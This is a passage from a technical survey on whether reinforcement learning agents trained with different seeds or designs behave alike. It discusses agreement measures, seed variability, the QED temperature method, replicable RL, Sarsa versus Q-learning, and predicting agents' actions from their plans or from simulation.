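κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To calculate pₑ, one multiplies the frequencies with which the two agents choose each action and adds up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. If the agents agree in 90% of states and chance would give 85%, kappa is 0.05/0.15, or about 0.33. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses kappa to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people.

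The CartPole runs show why the correction matters. Their agreement was 51.38%, while predicting each run's more common action in its own states would have been right 51.32% of the time. Kappa is about 0.21 when calculated over all 10,000 states, which looks like weak agreement, but practically zero when calculated separately for each run's states. The pooled figure is higher only because both agents push left more often in run 29's states than in run 11's, so it is safer to calculate kappa for each source of states and then average.

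*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes other weaknesses of kappa when it is used to compare classifiers. If both agents take the same single action in every state, pₑ is 1 and kappa is undefined. If their action frequencies differ, kappa can't reach 1. For example, an agent that pushes right in 90% of states and one that does so in 70% can agree in at most 80%, which limits kappa to 0.41. Reports should therefore give pₒ and pₑ alongside kappa.

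A measure of agreement should leave out states with only one legal action. If two agents agree in 90 of 100 states, but 60 of the 100 allow only one action, they agree in 30 of the other 40, or 75%. The measure should include states in which one legal action is far better than the rest, because the hypothesis predicts agreement there. But any competent agent would choose that action, so it helps to report agreement separately for states with large and small action gaps.

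A stricter baseline than pₑ is the agreement between two policies picked at random from the near-optimal class, which is 75% for the optimal policies of the plain grid. If trained agents agree in 90% of cells, replacing pₑ with 75% gives a score of 0.6. A positive score is evidence that training leads agents to the same part of the class, rather than to arbitrary policies within it. For larger tasks, simulation can supply the baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares AI models with people on questions about images, generates 100 artificial responders per model that match the model's accuracy but make their errors at random. The equivalent here would be artificial agents that choose at random among the near-optimal actions.

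Consecutive states in an episode resemble each other, so 10,000 states contain much less information than 10,000 independent observations. Liu resampled whole episodes and got a 95% interval of 50.5% to 52.3% for the agreement. This interval covers only the uncertainty about those two runs, so the agreement between another pair of seeds could fall well outside it.

### The noise floor

An agent can also behave differently from one test to the next. If it chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, it repeats its choice in the same state only 50.5% of the time. Two agents that agree in only about half of such states may therefore have the same policy. The difference between two tests of the same agent is the *noise floor*, and a difference between two agents means little unless it is clearly larger.

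Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured the noise floor on a real robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The arm's policies learned by imitating a human operator, not from rewards, so the results are relevant to measuring whether agents behave alike but not to whether reinforcement learning agents converge. In each test, a policy made one attempt at each of ten fixed arrangements of the balls.

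In twelve cases Cowling tested the same trained policy twice. The two scores differed by an average of 2.0 successes out of ten, and the outcome changed in 40 of the 120 arrangements. About 44 would have changed if every attempt had been an independent draw at the policy's average success rate. The two tests agreed 67% of the time, compared with 63% expected by chance, which gives a chance-corrected score of about 0.09. Event agreement between two different policies is unlikely to be higher.

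Cowling then tested whether models trained with different seeds differed by more than this. For one type of policy, π0.5, Cowling detected no difference between the trained models. For another, SmolVLA, four models trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times out of ten, a wider spread than chance would easily produce. Much of the difference came from whether the arm started moving at all.

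The third, Diffusion Policy, was harder to interpret. Scores from different models varied 3.0 times as much as independent draws would, but repeat tests of the same model varied 2.2 times as much. One model succeeded seven times out of ten and, six days later, only twice. Another seed had scored three, so from the first test alone, the two seeds would have seemed to behave very differently. By Cowling's estimate, two tests of ten attempts must differ by about six successes before chance is an unlikely explanation.

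Simulations allow more control. If the agents always take their preferred action and the experimenter replays the same random events, two runs of the same agent will be identical, so any difference between two agents is real. That difference may still be specific to those random events, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison with different ones.

### Comparing two designs

Testing the hypothesis requires measuring three differences in behavior, all with the same measure. The *within-agent* difference is between two tests of one trained agent, the *within-design* difference is between two training runs of the same design, and the *between-design* difference is between training runs of two different designs. If the hypothesis is true, the between-design difference should be only slightly larger than the within-design difference, and both should be small.

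The experimenter first fixes the task, including the discount, what the agents can observe, the margin for "trained well" and the rule that turns values into actions. The experimenter then trains each design several times. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and a trained agent to one rat, whose trip through a maze reveals little about the others. Runs that miss the margin are left out of the comparison, but the experimenter should report how many there were, because a design that rarely trains well is evidence against convergence.

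Each run then contributes the same number of states to one pool, and the experimenter calculates all three differences on that pool. Hussing and colleagues evaluate each method on its own states, which is reasonable for measuring how much one method varies. If each design had its own states here, one difference might be larger than another because of the states rather than the agents.

The table shows four possible results, with invented numbers for the share of states in which the chosen actions differ.

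| Within agent | Within design | Between designs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 5% | Both designs reach the same narrow class, as the hypothesis predicts. |
| 1% | 24% | 25% | The design makes little difference, but the class is wide. |
| 1% | 4% | 25% | Each design settles on its own way of doing the task. |
| 23% | 24% | 25% | The policies may be nearly the same, but the agents act too randomly for anyone to predict single actions well. |

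The last three rows would look identical without the within-agent and within-design differences. The within-design difference is also worth reporting separately for each design. If one design always takes the left corridor and the other picks a corridor depending on its random seed, the within-design differences are 0% and 50%, and their average of 25% describes neither design.

Ten runs of each of two designs give 45 pairs within each design and 100 pairs between them, but these 190 comparisons aren't independent, because each run appears in 19 pairs. A permutation test accounts for this. The experimenter shuffles the design labels among the runs many times and counts how often the between-design differences exceed the within-design differences by at least as much as they do with the true labels. With three runs per design, there are only ten ways to split the runs into two groups of three,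 so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. Four runs per design allow 35 splits and a p-value as low as 0.03.

To support the hypothesis, the experimenter has to decide beforehand how large a gap still counts as "little larger", then show that the gap's whole confidence interval lies below that limit. A high p-value doesn't show that the designs behave alike, because with few runs almost any result would give one.

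## Comparing repeated runs of one algorithm

The easiest test of the hypothesis is to train one design several times on the same task, changing only the random seed. If even these agents act differently, agents with different designs can't all act alike. Suppose two runs choose different actions in 24% of a set of states. In each of those states, a third agent of any design can match at most one of the two runs, so it must differ from one of them in at least 12% of the whole set.

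Passing the test proves less, because runs of one algorithm may share a behavior that comes from the algorithm. In the cliff example, every Sarsa agent keeps away from the edge, but a Q-learning agent does not.

The random seed alone can greatly affect training. *GzDRL* (2026) used the algorithm PPO to train a policy for a hovering task in a simulator that always responds identically to the same inputs. With the same settings and hardware throughout, the learning curves coincided across five runs with the same seed but varied widely across five runs with different seeds.

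Researchers first noticed differences between repeated runs in the agents' scores. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten random seeds each, and had every trained model play 100 games. With one algorithm, the pooled Space Invaders scores from all ten seeds clustered around two levels, while in Q\*bert the scores of a single trained model could form two clusters. Both studies measured only scores, so they can't show whether runs with equal scores behave alike.

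### High returns, different gaits

Hussing and colleagues, whose definition of behavioural consistency appeared earlier, published the most direct evidence in May 2026. They trained each algorithm ten times on each of 18 simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole, swimming like a fish and running on two or four legs. Each run lasted two million steps.

Both base algorithms are versions of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains a policy network, the *actor*, and networks that estimate action values, the *critics*. SAC also gives the agent an entropy bonus. The first version, SAC-LN, normalises the signals inside the critics to stop their estimates from growing without limit. The second, MAD-SAC, also trains the critics on artificial experience from a learned model of the environment.

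Both algorithms achieved high returns, but the KL divergence between runs was very large. The researchers took policies from three MAD-SAC training runs on a task where a simulated cheetah must run, started them from the same position, and watched 25 steps. One began with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump. Policies trained this way perform well on the task, so all three had learned to make the cheetah run, but with different movements.

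The gaits are better evidence of different behaviour than the KL figures alone. KL divergence can be large just because both policies are nearly deterministic. If two agents draw their actions from bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.01 and centres 0.1 apart, the divergence is 50, although the actions are almost the same. The averages also cover all ten runs, including any that learned poorly, so they don't compare only well-trained agents.

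Atari agents also differ from seed to seed. *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (2021) treated each of 20 agents, from four algorithms with five seeds each, as having its own style of play, and tried to identify which agent had produced a given recording. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeated the test on seven games and judged that its best measure worked well for most of them. This suggests that seeds leave recognisable traces, but they may be trivial. These games involve little randomness, so an agent tends to repeat itself, and one odd habit could be enough to identify it.

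### How small errors lead to different actions

Suppose one run produces value estimates of 1.00 and 0.90 for two actions, and another run produces 0.90 and 1.00. The estimates for each action differ by only 0.10, but greedy agents using them would always choose different actions.

With a Boltzmann rule at temperature 1, the first run chooses the first action with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or about 52.5%, and the second run does so with probability 47.5%. The KL divergence between them is

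(0.525 − 0.475) × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

At temperature 0.1, the probabilities are 73% and 27%, and the divergence is 0.46, about 90 times as large. The runs' values differ by the same amount in both cases, but the divergence depends on how large that difference is compared with the temperature.

Hussing and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Take one state with a finite number of actions, and let Δ be the largest difference between the two runs' values for any action. Choose a positive number k, and let both runs use the temperature

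α = Δ / k

or a fixed minimum temperature if that is higher. Then the KL divergence between their Boltzmann policies in that state is at most 2k.

The proof is short. A Boltzmann policy gives action a the probability exp(Q(a)/α)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(Q/α) over all actions. The logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities is therefore

log[π₁(a) / π₂(a)] = (Q₁(a) − Q₂(a)) / α + log(Z₂ / Z₁)

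The first term is at most Δ/α, which is at most k. Each term in the sum Z₂ is at most e^k times the matching term in Z₁, so the second logarithm is also at most k. The left-hand side is therefore at most 2k, and so is the KL divergence, which is its average over the first policy's actions.

In the example, Δ is 0.1, so k = 0.1 gives a temperature of 1. The theorem then guarantees a divergence of at most 0.2, and the actual divergence is 0.005. The bound is loose here, but it holds for any values and any finite number of actions.

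A high temperature makes the agents more random, which costs reward. In a second theorem, the researchers show that the cost can shrink during training. If two runs share a temperature and apply exact Bellman updates with the entropy bonus, each update multiplies the largest difference between their values by at most γ. The disagreement fades, and the temperature falls to its minimum. The error in the values that remains is at most

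γ · α_min · log|A| / (1 − γ)

where α_min is the minimum temperature and |A| is the number of actions. With a minimum of 0.01, four actions and a discount of 0.99, this comes to about 1.4, compared with a highest possible return of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Estimating the disagreement from a single run

The theorem requires each run to have access to the other's values, which independent runs lack. The researchers' practical method, Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), uses two critics within one run in place of two separate runs. SAC already trains two critics, so the extra computation is small. For each state, QED works as follows.

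1. Draw eight actions from the current policy.
2. Calculate how far apart the two critics' values are for each action.
3. Combine the eight differences into one number, the 0.9 *expectile*. This is a kind of average in which differences above the result count nine times as much as those below it.
4. Divide by k times the number of dimensions in the action, where k is now a setting that the experimenter chooses.
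5. Keep the result between a minimum, which is the temperature that ordinary SAC would use, and a maximum of 0.2.
6. Use the result as the temperature when updating the actor.

Suppose the critics differ by 0.1 on seven of the actions and by 0.5 on the eighth. The ordinary average is 0.15 and the expectile is 0.325. With six action dimensions and k = 0.4, the temperature is 0.325/2.4, about 0.14. If all the differences later shrink to a tenth of their size, the temperature does too, unless it reaches its minimum first.

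The theorem uses the largest difference over all actions, but searching for that maximum would tend to select actions the agent has never tried, where the critics' estimates are unreliable. Sampling actions from the policy and taking an expectile avoids this.

The researchers tested how well disagreement between the two critics can stand in for disagreement between runs with different seeds. Across the 18 tasks, critic disagreement early in training accounted for 77% of the variation in disagreement between seeds. This is good evidence that critics disagree most on the tasks where runs do, but weaker evidence about individual states. Both critics also learn from the same experience, so if one run never discovers a gait that another run uses, its critics may agree with each other and still be wrong about what the other run will do.

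A high temperature can also ruin training. The researchers demonstrate this with a task that has a single state and actions between −5 and 5. Rewards peak at −2 and 2, but the agent learns only from recorded actions between −3 and 0. At a temperature of 0.1, it finds the peak at −2. At 0.15, the entropy bonus makes it consider a much wider range of actions, including many for which the critics have no data. The critics overestimate the values of those actions, and the policy drifts away from both peaks. QED therefore needs a base algorithm that handles unfamiliar actions well.

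### What QED changed

QED cut the divergence between runs about a hundredfold for both algorithms, without lowering returns when k was well chosen. At the tightest setting, where the divergence was close to 1, MAD-SAC lost roughly 5% of its return and SAC-LN more than 10%. Agents also learned more slowly, because they kept exploring until their critics agreed.

As k decreased, the variation in returns fell by up to half for MAD-SAC. It did not fall for SAC-LN, because some runs became unstable and failed to learn. A method that makes successful runs more alike could therefore weaken the case for convergence if it also makes the design less likely to train well.

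A fixed high temperature also makes policies more alike, but with a lower return. At the lowest divergence the researchers measured, MAD-SAC's mean return was about 7% lower with a fixed temperature than with QED. With QED, the temperature can fall once the critics agree.

One of the clearest improvements was on a task where a one-legged robot has to hop. Published algorithms achieve mean returns of 250 to 500 on it, with confidence intervals often half as wide as the mean. QED raised the return of MAD-SAC, and at k = 0.2 all the runs converged to the same performance. Different ways of hopping can earn equal returns, but the policies' divergence also fell.

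Results were weaker on tasks with many dimensions, where making the runs alike reduced return more. The divergence often stayed above 1, which the researchers consider an important threshold for similar behaviour over many steps. For two bell curves of equal width in one dimension, a divergence of 1 means the centres are 1.4 standard deviations apart. Since divergences add up over an episode, the agents' paths can separate quickly.

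### More alike, but harder to predict

A lower divergence doesn't necessarily help an observer predict what a run will do. In the example with two actions, an observer with only the task description couldn't tell the two runs apart, while one with a long history of the run in question would know which action that run prefers. The table shows the highest accuracy each observer could reach, averaged over the two runs.

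| Temperature | KL divergence | Chance that the runs choose the same action | Ceiling with the task description | Ceiling with a long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | infinite | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 39% | 50% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 50% | 50% | 52.5% |

As the temperature rises, the policies become almost identical, but the observer with the task description gains nothing and the observer with a history loses nearly all of its advantage. Reporting only the KL divergence would make this look like strong support for the hypothesis.

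The same could be true of the QED results. Wider bell curves lower the divergence even if their centres don't move, and curves ten times as wide would account for the whole improvement.

Hussing and colleagues therefore checked whether the actions themselves had moved closer together. They ran the MAD-SAC policies for 20 episodes of 100 steps on each task and added up the distances between the actions of every pair of policies over all steps. The total was much lower with QED, and lower still with smaller k. They conclude that the average actions had moved closer together and that greater randomness did not explain the whole effect.

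This is reasonable evidence, although it comes with no measure of uncertainty. Alternatively, the entropy bonus could be pulling every policy towards the uniform one, and average actions towards the middle of the range. The agents would then be close together because they all did very little. But such agents would score badly, and the returns hardly fell.

The cheetah also looked more consistent. With QED, every run the researchers compared began with the same wide jump. Someone who had watched one of these runs could have predicted how the next would start, but the task description alone gives no obvious reason to expect a wide jump instead of a walk. So QED may let an overseer predict one run from the history of another, which is useful, but the hypothesis is about prediction without any history.

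The task was the same with and without QED, so the similarity came from the change in the algorithm. Ordinary training, without QED, left the runs far apart. This shows that designers can narrow the class of policies an algorithm produces, but it counts against the claim that the task narrows that class by itself.

### Demanding identical policies

Research on *replicable* reinforcement learning sets a stricter standard, under which two runs have to produce exactly the same policy. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2023) calls an algorithm ρ-replicable if two runs produce different policies with probability at most ρ. The runs collect their data independently but share their internal randomness, such as the starting weights. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar definition and notes that a shared random seed can supply this randomness.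 An ordinary seed study instead changes the seed between runs.

Ordinary algorithms fail this standard even on small tasks. Eaton and colleagues built a grid with two goals, where a move goes off to one side 30% of the time. The same Q-learning procedure produced one policy that headed mostly for the left goal and another that headed mostly for the right.

Their remedy is to round the estimates to a grid that both runs shift by the same random amount. Suppose two runs estimate a value as 0.498 and 0.503. On a fixed grid with boundaries at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, these fall in different intervals and round to the midpoints, 0.45 and 0.55. With the random shift, a boundary falls between the estimates with probability 0.005/0.1, or 5%. Otherwise both runs get exactly the same number. Rounding adds an error of up to 0.05.

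Exact agreement requires a lot of data. The plain 3-by-3 grid has eight non-goal cells and four actions, so there are 32 values to round. Keeping the total risk of a mismatch in one round of updates below 20% means limiting the risk for each value to about 0.6%. The two runs' estimates must then be eight times closer than in the example. Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, this takes about 64 times as much data. In the general guarantee, the extra data needed also grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs.

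Two runs of an agent that explores can also diverge because many algorithms treat an action as "known" once the agent has tried it often enough. With a fixed threshold of 100, an action tried 99 times in one run and 101 times in the other would be known in only one of them, and the runs would then explore differently. Eaton and colleagues use a random threshold that both runs share, so that the threshold rarely falls between the two runs' counts.

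Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extend the guarantees to tasks with too many states for a table, if rewards and transitions depend linearly on a set of known features. For an agent that has to explore, the number of episodes in the guarantee grows with the 56th power of the number of features and the 62nd power of the episode length. No one could collect that much data, but a simpler version of the algorithm worked with far less. When the researchers trained a linear agent for CartPole 100 times on different samples of recorded data, a fraction of the available data was enough for replicability, which tended to coincide with high returns.

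They also rounded the values that neural networks learn for two Atari games, MsPacman and Breakout. They trained 15 runs of each version and measured action agreement on recorded expert play. Rounding raised agreement in both games. They suggest this is partly because many action gaps in these games are small. When two actions' values round to the same number, the runs can break the tie in the same way instead of choosing different actions because of small errors in their values.

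In Breakout, however, the agents with rounding alone had low returns because they sometimes agreed on the wrong actions. Adding regularisation, which discourages extreme network weights, preserved the higher agreement, and returns were no worse than the ordinary algorithm's. Regularisation alone did not produce high agreement.

Replicability allows the policy to depend on the random seed, but the hypothesis does not. A perfectly replicable algorithm could produce an agent that heads for the left goal with one seed and the right goal with another. Runs that shared a seed would match exactly, but an observer who knew the task and not the seed would have to guess which goal the agent would head for.

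### Seeds in language model training

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a model that has already learned to write, so runs start with much more in common. *WinDOM* (2026) used GRPO to train a small model to locate items on a computer screen, in three runs that started from the same weights. GRPO has the model answer each prompt several times and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The seed determined which 8,000 training examples the model saw, their order, and the random choices it made while producing answers. Accuracy on three tests varied between seeds by only 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, less than the differences between training recipes.

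*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found similar stability in mathematics. Three GRPO runs averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% over six benchmarks. But two models that each solve half the problems could solve the same half or opposite halves, so these averages again show only that the runs have similar returns.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, August 2026) examined more than scores. In the study, the language model Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation, writes out its reasoning, and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Mendi and Bent trained it with two rewards. One was given only for correct decisions, and the other added a 30% bonus for a correct decision if the model would have decided differently had its reasoning stopped partway.

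In one test they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler text, and in another they kept only the first half. Before this training, the filler changed 40.3% of the decisions and the half-length reasoning changed 27.7%. They use the difference, 12.6 percentage points, to measure how strongly decisions depend on the content of the reasoning. They trained three runs with each reward.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
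|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

The averages for the two rewards differ by 5.6 points, while results from different seeds under the first reward differ by up to 18 points. Each of the six results was statistically significant, although one had the opposite sign to the rest. Those tests count individual decisions, so they can show how one trained model behaves but not how a model trained with another seed will behave. Mendi and Bent therefore treat the training run as the unit of comparison.

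This result fits poorly with the hypothesis, because the reward should be the most useful part of the task description for predicting what an agent will do. In this experiment, changing the reward had a smaller measured effect than changing the seed. The evidence is limited, though. Neither reward made the model's decisions much better than they were before training, so the agents were hardly well trained. The measure also concerns what the decisions depend on, and two runs could make the same decisions for different reasons. With only three runs per reward, the experiment could also easily miss a real difference between the rewards.

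Apparent differences between seeds may also be mostly noise from the evaluation. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined how training problems are sorted by difficulty, based on a language model's sampled answers. With 32 answers per problem, the sets of problems given a particular label had an overlap of 0.751 between models trained with different seeds, where 1 would mean identical sets. The overlap was only 0.798 when the same model was evaluated twice. Repeating the evaluation therefore produced about 81% as much disagreement as changing the seed (0.202 against 0.249). With 128 answers per problem, the figure was about 74%, though it came from a single pair of seeds.

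## Comparing agents with different designs

*Numerical Computing with Python* codes the cliff example introduced earlier as a grid four cells high and twelve wide. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner. The ten cells between them are the cliff. Every ordinary move has a reward of −1. Stepping into the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. While they learn, both agents take a random action a tenth of the time.

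Q-learning learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge and takes 13 steps: up one cell, right eleven and down one. Sarsa usually learns to walk along the top row, which takes 17 steps. Both agents reach the goal, so they agree perfectly on that event, but their routes share only three cells and their state overlap is 18%.

### How the update rules differ

After each step, both algorithms move their estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards a target:

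Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [target − Q(s, a)]

The step size η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Only the target differs:

Q-learning: target = r + γ · max Q(s′, b)

Sarsa: target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning's update uses the highest value among all actions b in the next state s′, while Sarsa's uses the value of a′, the action the agent chooses there, even if that choice is random. Sarsa is named after the terms in its update, s, a, r, s′ and a′.

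Suppose an agent moves right along the edge into a cell ten steps from the goal, and its estimates are correct for an agent that never slips. In the new cell, "right" is worth −10, "up" and "left" are worth −12, and "down" is worth −113 (100 for the fall and 13 for the walk from the start). Q-learning's target is −1 − 10 = −11, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa's target is also −11 if the agent goes right again, which happens 92.5% of the time. It is −13 if the agent slips up or left (5%) and −114 if it slips down (2.5%), so Sarsa's average target is −13.7.

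Every cell along the edge adds a similar loss. Over ten cells, the total is far greater than the loss from a few extra steps, so Sarsa estimates a lower value for the path along the edge than for a longer path away from it.

Even someone who knows the algorithm could predict the wrong route. From the second row from the top, the agent falls only if it slips down twice in close succession. By a rough calculation, a 15-step route along that row is better than the top row, even with the slips. Sarsa probably ends up on the top row because one fall lowers its estimates for nearby cells, and it then rarely revisits them to correct those estimates.

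Which of these two agents is better depends on whether the score includes the random steps. Without them, Q-learning's route scores −13 and Sarsa's −17, which is 31% worse. With them, the Q-learning agent has about a 22% chance of falling each time it walks along the edge, and Sarsa has the better average. Either way, an experimenter who accepts only agents within a narrow margin of the best score would reject one of the two. The cliff is therefore good evidence that a learning rule can lead an agent to optimise something other than the score the experimenter has in mind, but weak evidence about agents that do equally well on the same score.

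### What happens as exploration fades

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that Sarsa also reaches an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state it keeps visiting and its choices become greedy in the limit. One suitable rule explores with probability c/n, where n is the number of visits to the state so far and c is between 0 and 1. With c at 0.5, the chance of exploring is 5% on the tenth visit and 0.05% on the thousandth. These probabilities approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the agent never entirely stops exploring.

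The core of the proof is to write Sarsa's target as Q-learning's target plus a correction:

γ · [Q(s′, a′) − max Q(s′, b)]

The correction is zero when the agent takes the action it rates best and negative when it takes a worse one. As random actions become rare, the average correction goes to zero. That leaves Q-learning's update, which on average shrinks the largest error in the values by a factor of γ. The theorem assumes a discount below 1, values stored in a table, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate.

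Switching exploration off after training doesn't have the same effect. If both agents train with 10% random actions and then act greedily in testing, Sarsa still takes the longer route, because its value estimates include the losses from those random actions. Comparing designs therefore requires matching the exploration schedule during training as well as the action rule at test time. Exploration also has to fade early enough in training for the value estimates to adjust.

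Singh and colleagues also give a three-state example in which the best action depends on how much the agent explores. With a discount of 0.9 and no exploration, action r is worth 75.8 in one of the states and action l is worth 74.9. If half of the agent's actions are exploratory, l is worth 58.8 and r 58.6, because r can lead the agent to take a penalized action later. The gap is then only 0.2, so an agent is sure to prefer l only if its estimates are accurate to within 0.1.

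The behaviour at the cliff depends on whether the target takes the slips into account, and much less on the rest of the algorithm. Expected Sarsa helps to show this. Its target averages the values of all possible next actions, weighted by the probability of taking each. It takes the slips into account, as Sarsa does, when those probabilities are the exploring agent's, but is the same as Q-learning when they are a greedy agent's.

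### Agents that see and remember different amounts

Designs can also differ in what the agent can see and remember. An early paper, *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), proposes that deep reinforcement learning agents in a varied population should share at least some patterns of behaviour if they overlap in task, structure and learning algorithm. The patterns should diverge systematically as those factors vary, and individual agents may have quirks because training left them in different local optima. This claim is weaker than the Rational Agent Hypothesis because it makes similarity depend on the design as well as the task.

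The researchers trained three groups of agents in 11-by-11 mazes with randomly placed walls. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a subgoal and another 1 for ending the episode on its preferred object out of four. Ending on any other object earned nothing.

| Group | What the agent observes | Memory | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Its own last action and reward | Yes | Walks until it hits a wall, then turns |
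| Sighted, no memory | The 5-by-5 area around it | No | Takes objects as it comes across them |
| Sighted, with memory | The 5-by-5 area around it | Yes | Explores the interior and looks for the subgoal |

Most of this variation is what one would expect from hidden state, so an observer who knew only the task and what each group could perceive could have predicted much of it.

The sighted agents without memory are harder to explain in that way. Some followed walls by the left-hand rule and others by the right-hand rule, a split the researchers discovered only when their prediction network separated the two groups. The agents all had the same design and task. Poor training is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers kept only the best 20 of 33 runs for each type of agent. The two rules are mirror images, like the tied routes in the plain grid, and an observer cannot tell from the task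 description which one a particular run will use.

Some differences in design hardly affected behaviour. In a further experiment with several fields of view, blind agents and those with a 3-by-3 view were easy to distinguish from the rest by their past behaviour, but agents with 7-by-7 and 9-by-9 views were hard to tell apart.

The field of view mattered most when the maze changed. The researchers sometimes swapped the objects' positions as an agent reached the subgoal. If the agent couldn't see the swap, its next action didn't change, and it could head back to where its preferred object used to be. An observer who sees the whole maze and assumes that the agent does too would predict this behavior incorrectly.

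### Predicting an agent before it has acted

The researchers trained the prediction network, ToMnet, on the recorded behaviour of 120 agents and tested it on 120 others. The test agents came from only 30 trained networks, each used four times with the objects relabelled. ToMnet's score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the action the agent took. A uniform guess among the five actions scores log 5, or about 1.61. The last column below converts each score back into a typical probability.

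| Information available | Loss | Typical probability of the true action |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform guess) | 1.61 | 20% |
| Current state | 1.12 | 33% |
| Current state and the episode so far | 0.98 | 38% |
| Current state and four past episodes | 0.86 | 42% |
| All of these | 0.73 | 48% |

ToMnet therefore beat a uniform guess before it had seen any of the agent's behaviour. The researchers explain a similar result in a simpler experiment, where the agents calculated their optimal policies exactly but preferred different objects. All of these agents acted alike in some places. They moved out of corners, for example, and an agent shut in with a single object took it whatever its preference, because that ended the episode and stopped the penalty for each move. The trained agents probably shared some behaviour for similar reasons.

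This is some evidence that agents are predictable, but ToMnet learned from the behaviour of 120 similar agents rather than from a task description, so it could pick up habits that the task doesn't imply. It also had to infer which object each agent preferred, which is part of the reward and would be included in a task description. Some of the improvement from seeing past episodes therefore comes from learning about the reward, and we can't tell from the table how much.

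When the researchers gave ToMnet a summary of a different agent's past behaviour, its loss rose from 0.73 to 1.69, worse than a uniform guess, so the agents didn't all act alike. But the two agents in a swap could differ in preference, sight and memory at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of design.

### Four designs playing Sokoban

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* covers designs that receive the same picture of the task and process it differently. The task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull, so a badly placed box may be stuck for good. Most importantly for the hypothesis, there are several ways to solve a level. The researchers trained four designs for 25 million steps, with three runs of each:

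- MuZero learns a model of the task and runs 100 simulations with it before every move.
- Thinker also learns a model, but it learns how to use the model for planning instead of following a fixed search procedure.
- DRC has no explicit model. Its recurrent network goes through several internal steps per move, and it plays better when it has more of them, which suggests some form of planning.
- IMPALA has no model and shows no sign of planning.

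The researchers then recorded up to 50,000 steps of each agent's play, with the agent always taking its most probable action. They trained a separate network on these records to predict the agent's next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. Random guessing among the four directions would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

For MuZero, a predictor given only the current state and action was right 40% of the time. When it was also given MuZero's plan, the line of play that MuZero's search visited most often, it was right 87% of the time. If errors were independent, these figures would correspond to about 83% and 97% accuracy per action. MuZero may not follow this plan, because it searches again at every step.

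Thinker's plans helped about as much. For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers used the networks' internal activations instead, and accuracy improved only moderately. They suggest that the activations may contain something like a plan, or may simply describe the current state in a form easier to learn from. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

The researchers also tried to predict whether the agent would stand on a particular tile within five steps. They chose an empty tile at random and painted it blue, which had no effect on the game. Plans improved these predictions, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't, probably because those agents had no reason to represent a tile that never affected their reward. MuZero and Thinker had an advantage apart from planning itself, because the researchers had trained these agents' models to reproduce the whole picture, including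 the blue tile.

### Simulating the agent instead

An overseer who can't read an agent's plan can run the agent in a simulation and watch what it does. The researchers did this with DRC and IMPALA. They trained a model of Sokoban alongside each agent, let the agent play five steps inside it, and gave the result to the predictor. The predictor was even more accurate than when it was given the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The learned model was so close to the real game that the agent behaved almost identically in both.

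To see what happens with a worse model, they repeated the tests in three harder settings. In one, the model was much smaller and sometimes showed a box passing through a wall. In another, the game ignored the agent's action a quarter of the time, which the model could not represent. In the third, the picture showed the agent up to one step away from its true position.

Accuracy in predicting actions generally fell less with plans than with simulation. The researchers argue that a plan can be useful even when the model behind it gets many details wrong, because MuZero's search relies on good estimates of rewards and values rather than an accurate picture. An agent in a bad simulation may face states it never met in training and act in ways it wouldn't in the real game. Neither method was consistently better at predicting events. These tests used only one trained agent per design in each setting,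 so an unusual seed could have affected any comparison.

The study is good evidence that design affects how well an overseer with access to an agent's internals can predict it. It doesn't show whether the four designs act alike, because the researchers never compared the agents' actions with each other. Each predictor learned from the play of the agent it had to predict, so its accuracy measures how regular that agent is. Two agents could each be predicted with 87% accuracy and never make the same move. The designs also solved different numbers of levels, with Thinker solving the most, so a comparison would have to separate differences in style from differences in skill.

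### Did the mice and the machine have the same reward?

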